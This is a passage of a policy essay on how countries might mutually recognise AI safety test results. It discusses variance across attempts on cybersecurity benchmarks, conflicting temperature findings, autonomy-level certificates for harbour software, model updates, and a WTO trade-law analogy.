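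People also disagreed with each other over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test. That would make the verdicts more consistent, but somebody would still have to decide what the right answer is in each case.

#### Hacking tasks

In the cybersecurity part, testers from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two other models hacking puzzles from two collections, Cybench and Intercode. They began with the same settings, then varied them one at a time. Removing a single tool or changing the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. The choice of collection affected the results most, because Cybench was much harder.

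The same model often solved a puzzle on one attempt and failed it on another. For one model, this happened on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles. If a model solves a puzzle 20% of the time, a tester that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a tester that allows ten will see at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Partners that accept each other's results have to agree on the number of attempts and on whether one success counts as solving the puzzle.

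The testers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt the model they call E but did not affect F, while UK AISI's summary reverses the two. A partner that relied on the summary could choose the wrong settings for its own tests, so recognition should also cover the underlying data.

The institutes wanted to improve their methods and did not name the models, so nobody could use the results to approve or reject a model. They have since moved towards common practice with NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes guidance on setting objectives and selecting tests. According to NIST (2026), the American institute hosted discussions on the subject in December 2025 and said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Common methods could let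 members accept each other's measurements, but members would still need an agreement on how to use them.

### Approving a level of autonomy

An approval for a shared AI system is harder to transfer than one for a liqueur, because test results depend on where and how people use the system. Suppose A's laboratory approves the harbour software at level 1 after a test with 60 alerts an hour, which gives the officer a minute for each. C's harbour produces 600 alerts an hour, which leaves six seconds for each. The software and the rule are the same, but the officer in C's harbour may be approving almost everything without looking. A useful certificate would state the level of autonomy, the tools the system can use, and the maximum number of alerts per officer per hour.

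AI models also change after approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designers specify the behaviour in advance. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training or deployment, and the supplier may update the model outside the system owner's control. If each monthly update has a 2% chance of breaking something the laboratory tested, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 1 − 0.98^12, or 22%.

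C could accept the certificate for only one version of the model and require new tests after each update. That would delay all updates, including security fixes. A compromise is to allow urgent fixes immediately but lower the model's level of autonomy, so that an officer approves each action until the laboratory has finished testing.

Better tests won't settle a disagreement about values. A laboratory can measure how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a military vessel, but it can't determine whether a machine should be allowed to use lethal force without a human decision. Thurnherr similarly argues that, for AI in general, countries should be able to use evidence to agree on how likely a risk is, but may each want to decide how much risk to accept.

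Trade law has dealt with a comparable disagreement. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to keep sea turtles from drowning in their nets. Protecting the turtles did not change the shrimp that Americans ate, so the dispute was about how other countries should fish. World Trade Organization judges first found the ban arbitrary, partly because the affected countries had no formal chance to respond, but later accepted it with conditions.

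C could treat A's autonomy rules the same way. It could accept A's measurements of the software's error rate and let A's laboratories certify that the approval step works. It could still refuse software that fires without approval, as long as it told A the reason in advance, applied the same rule to B, and gave both a chance to object.
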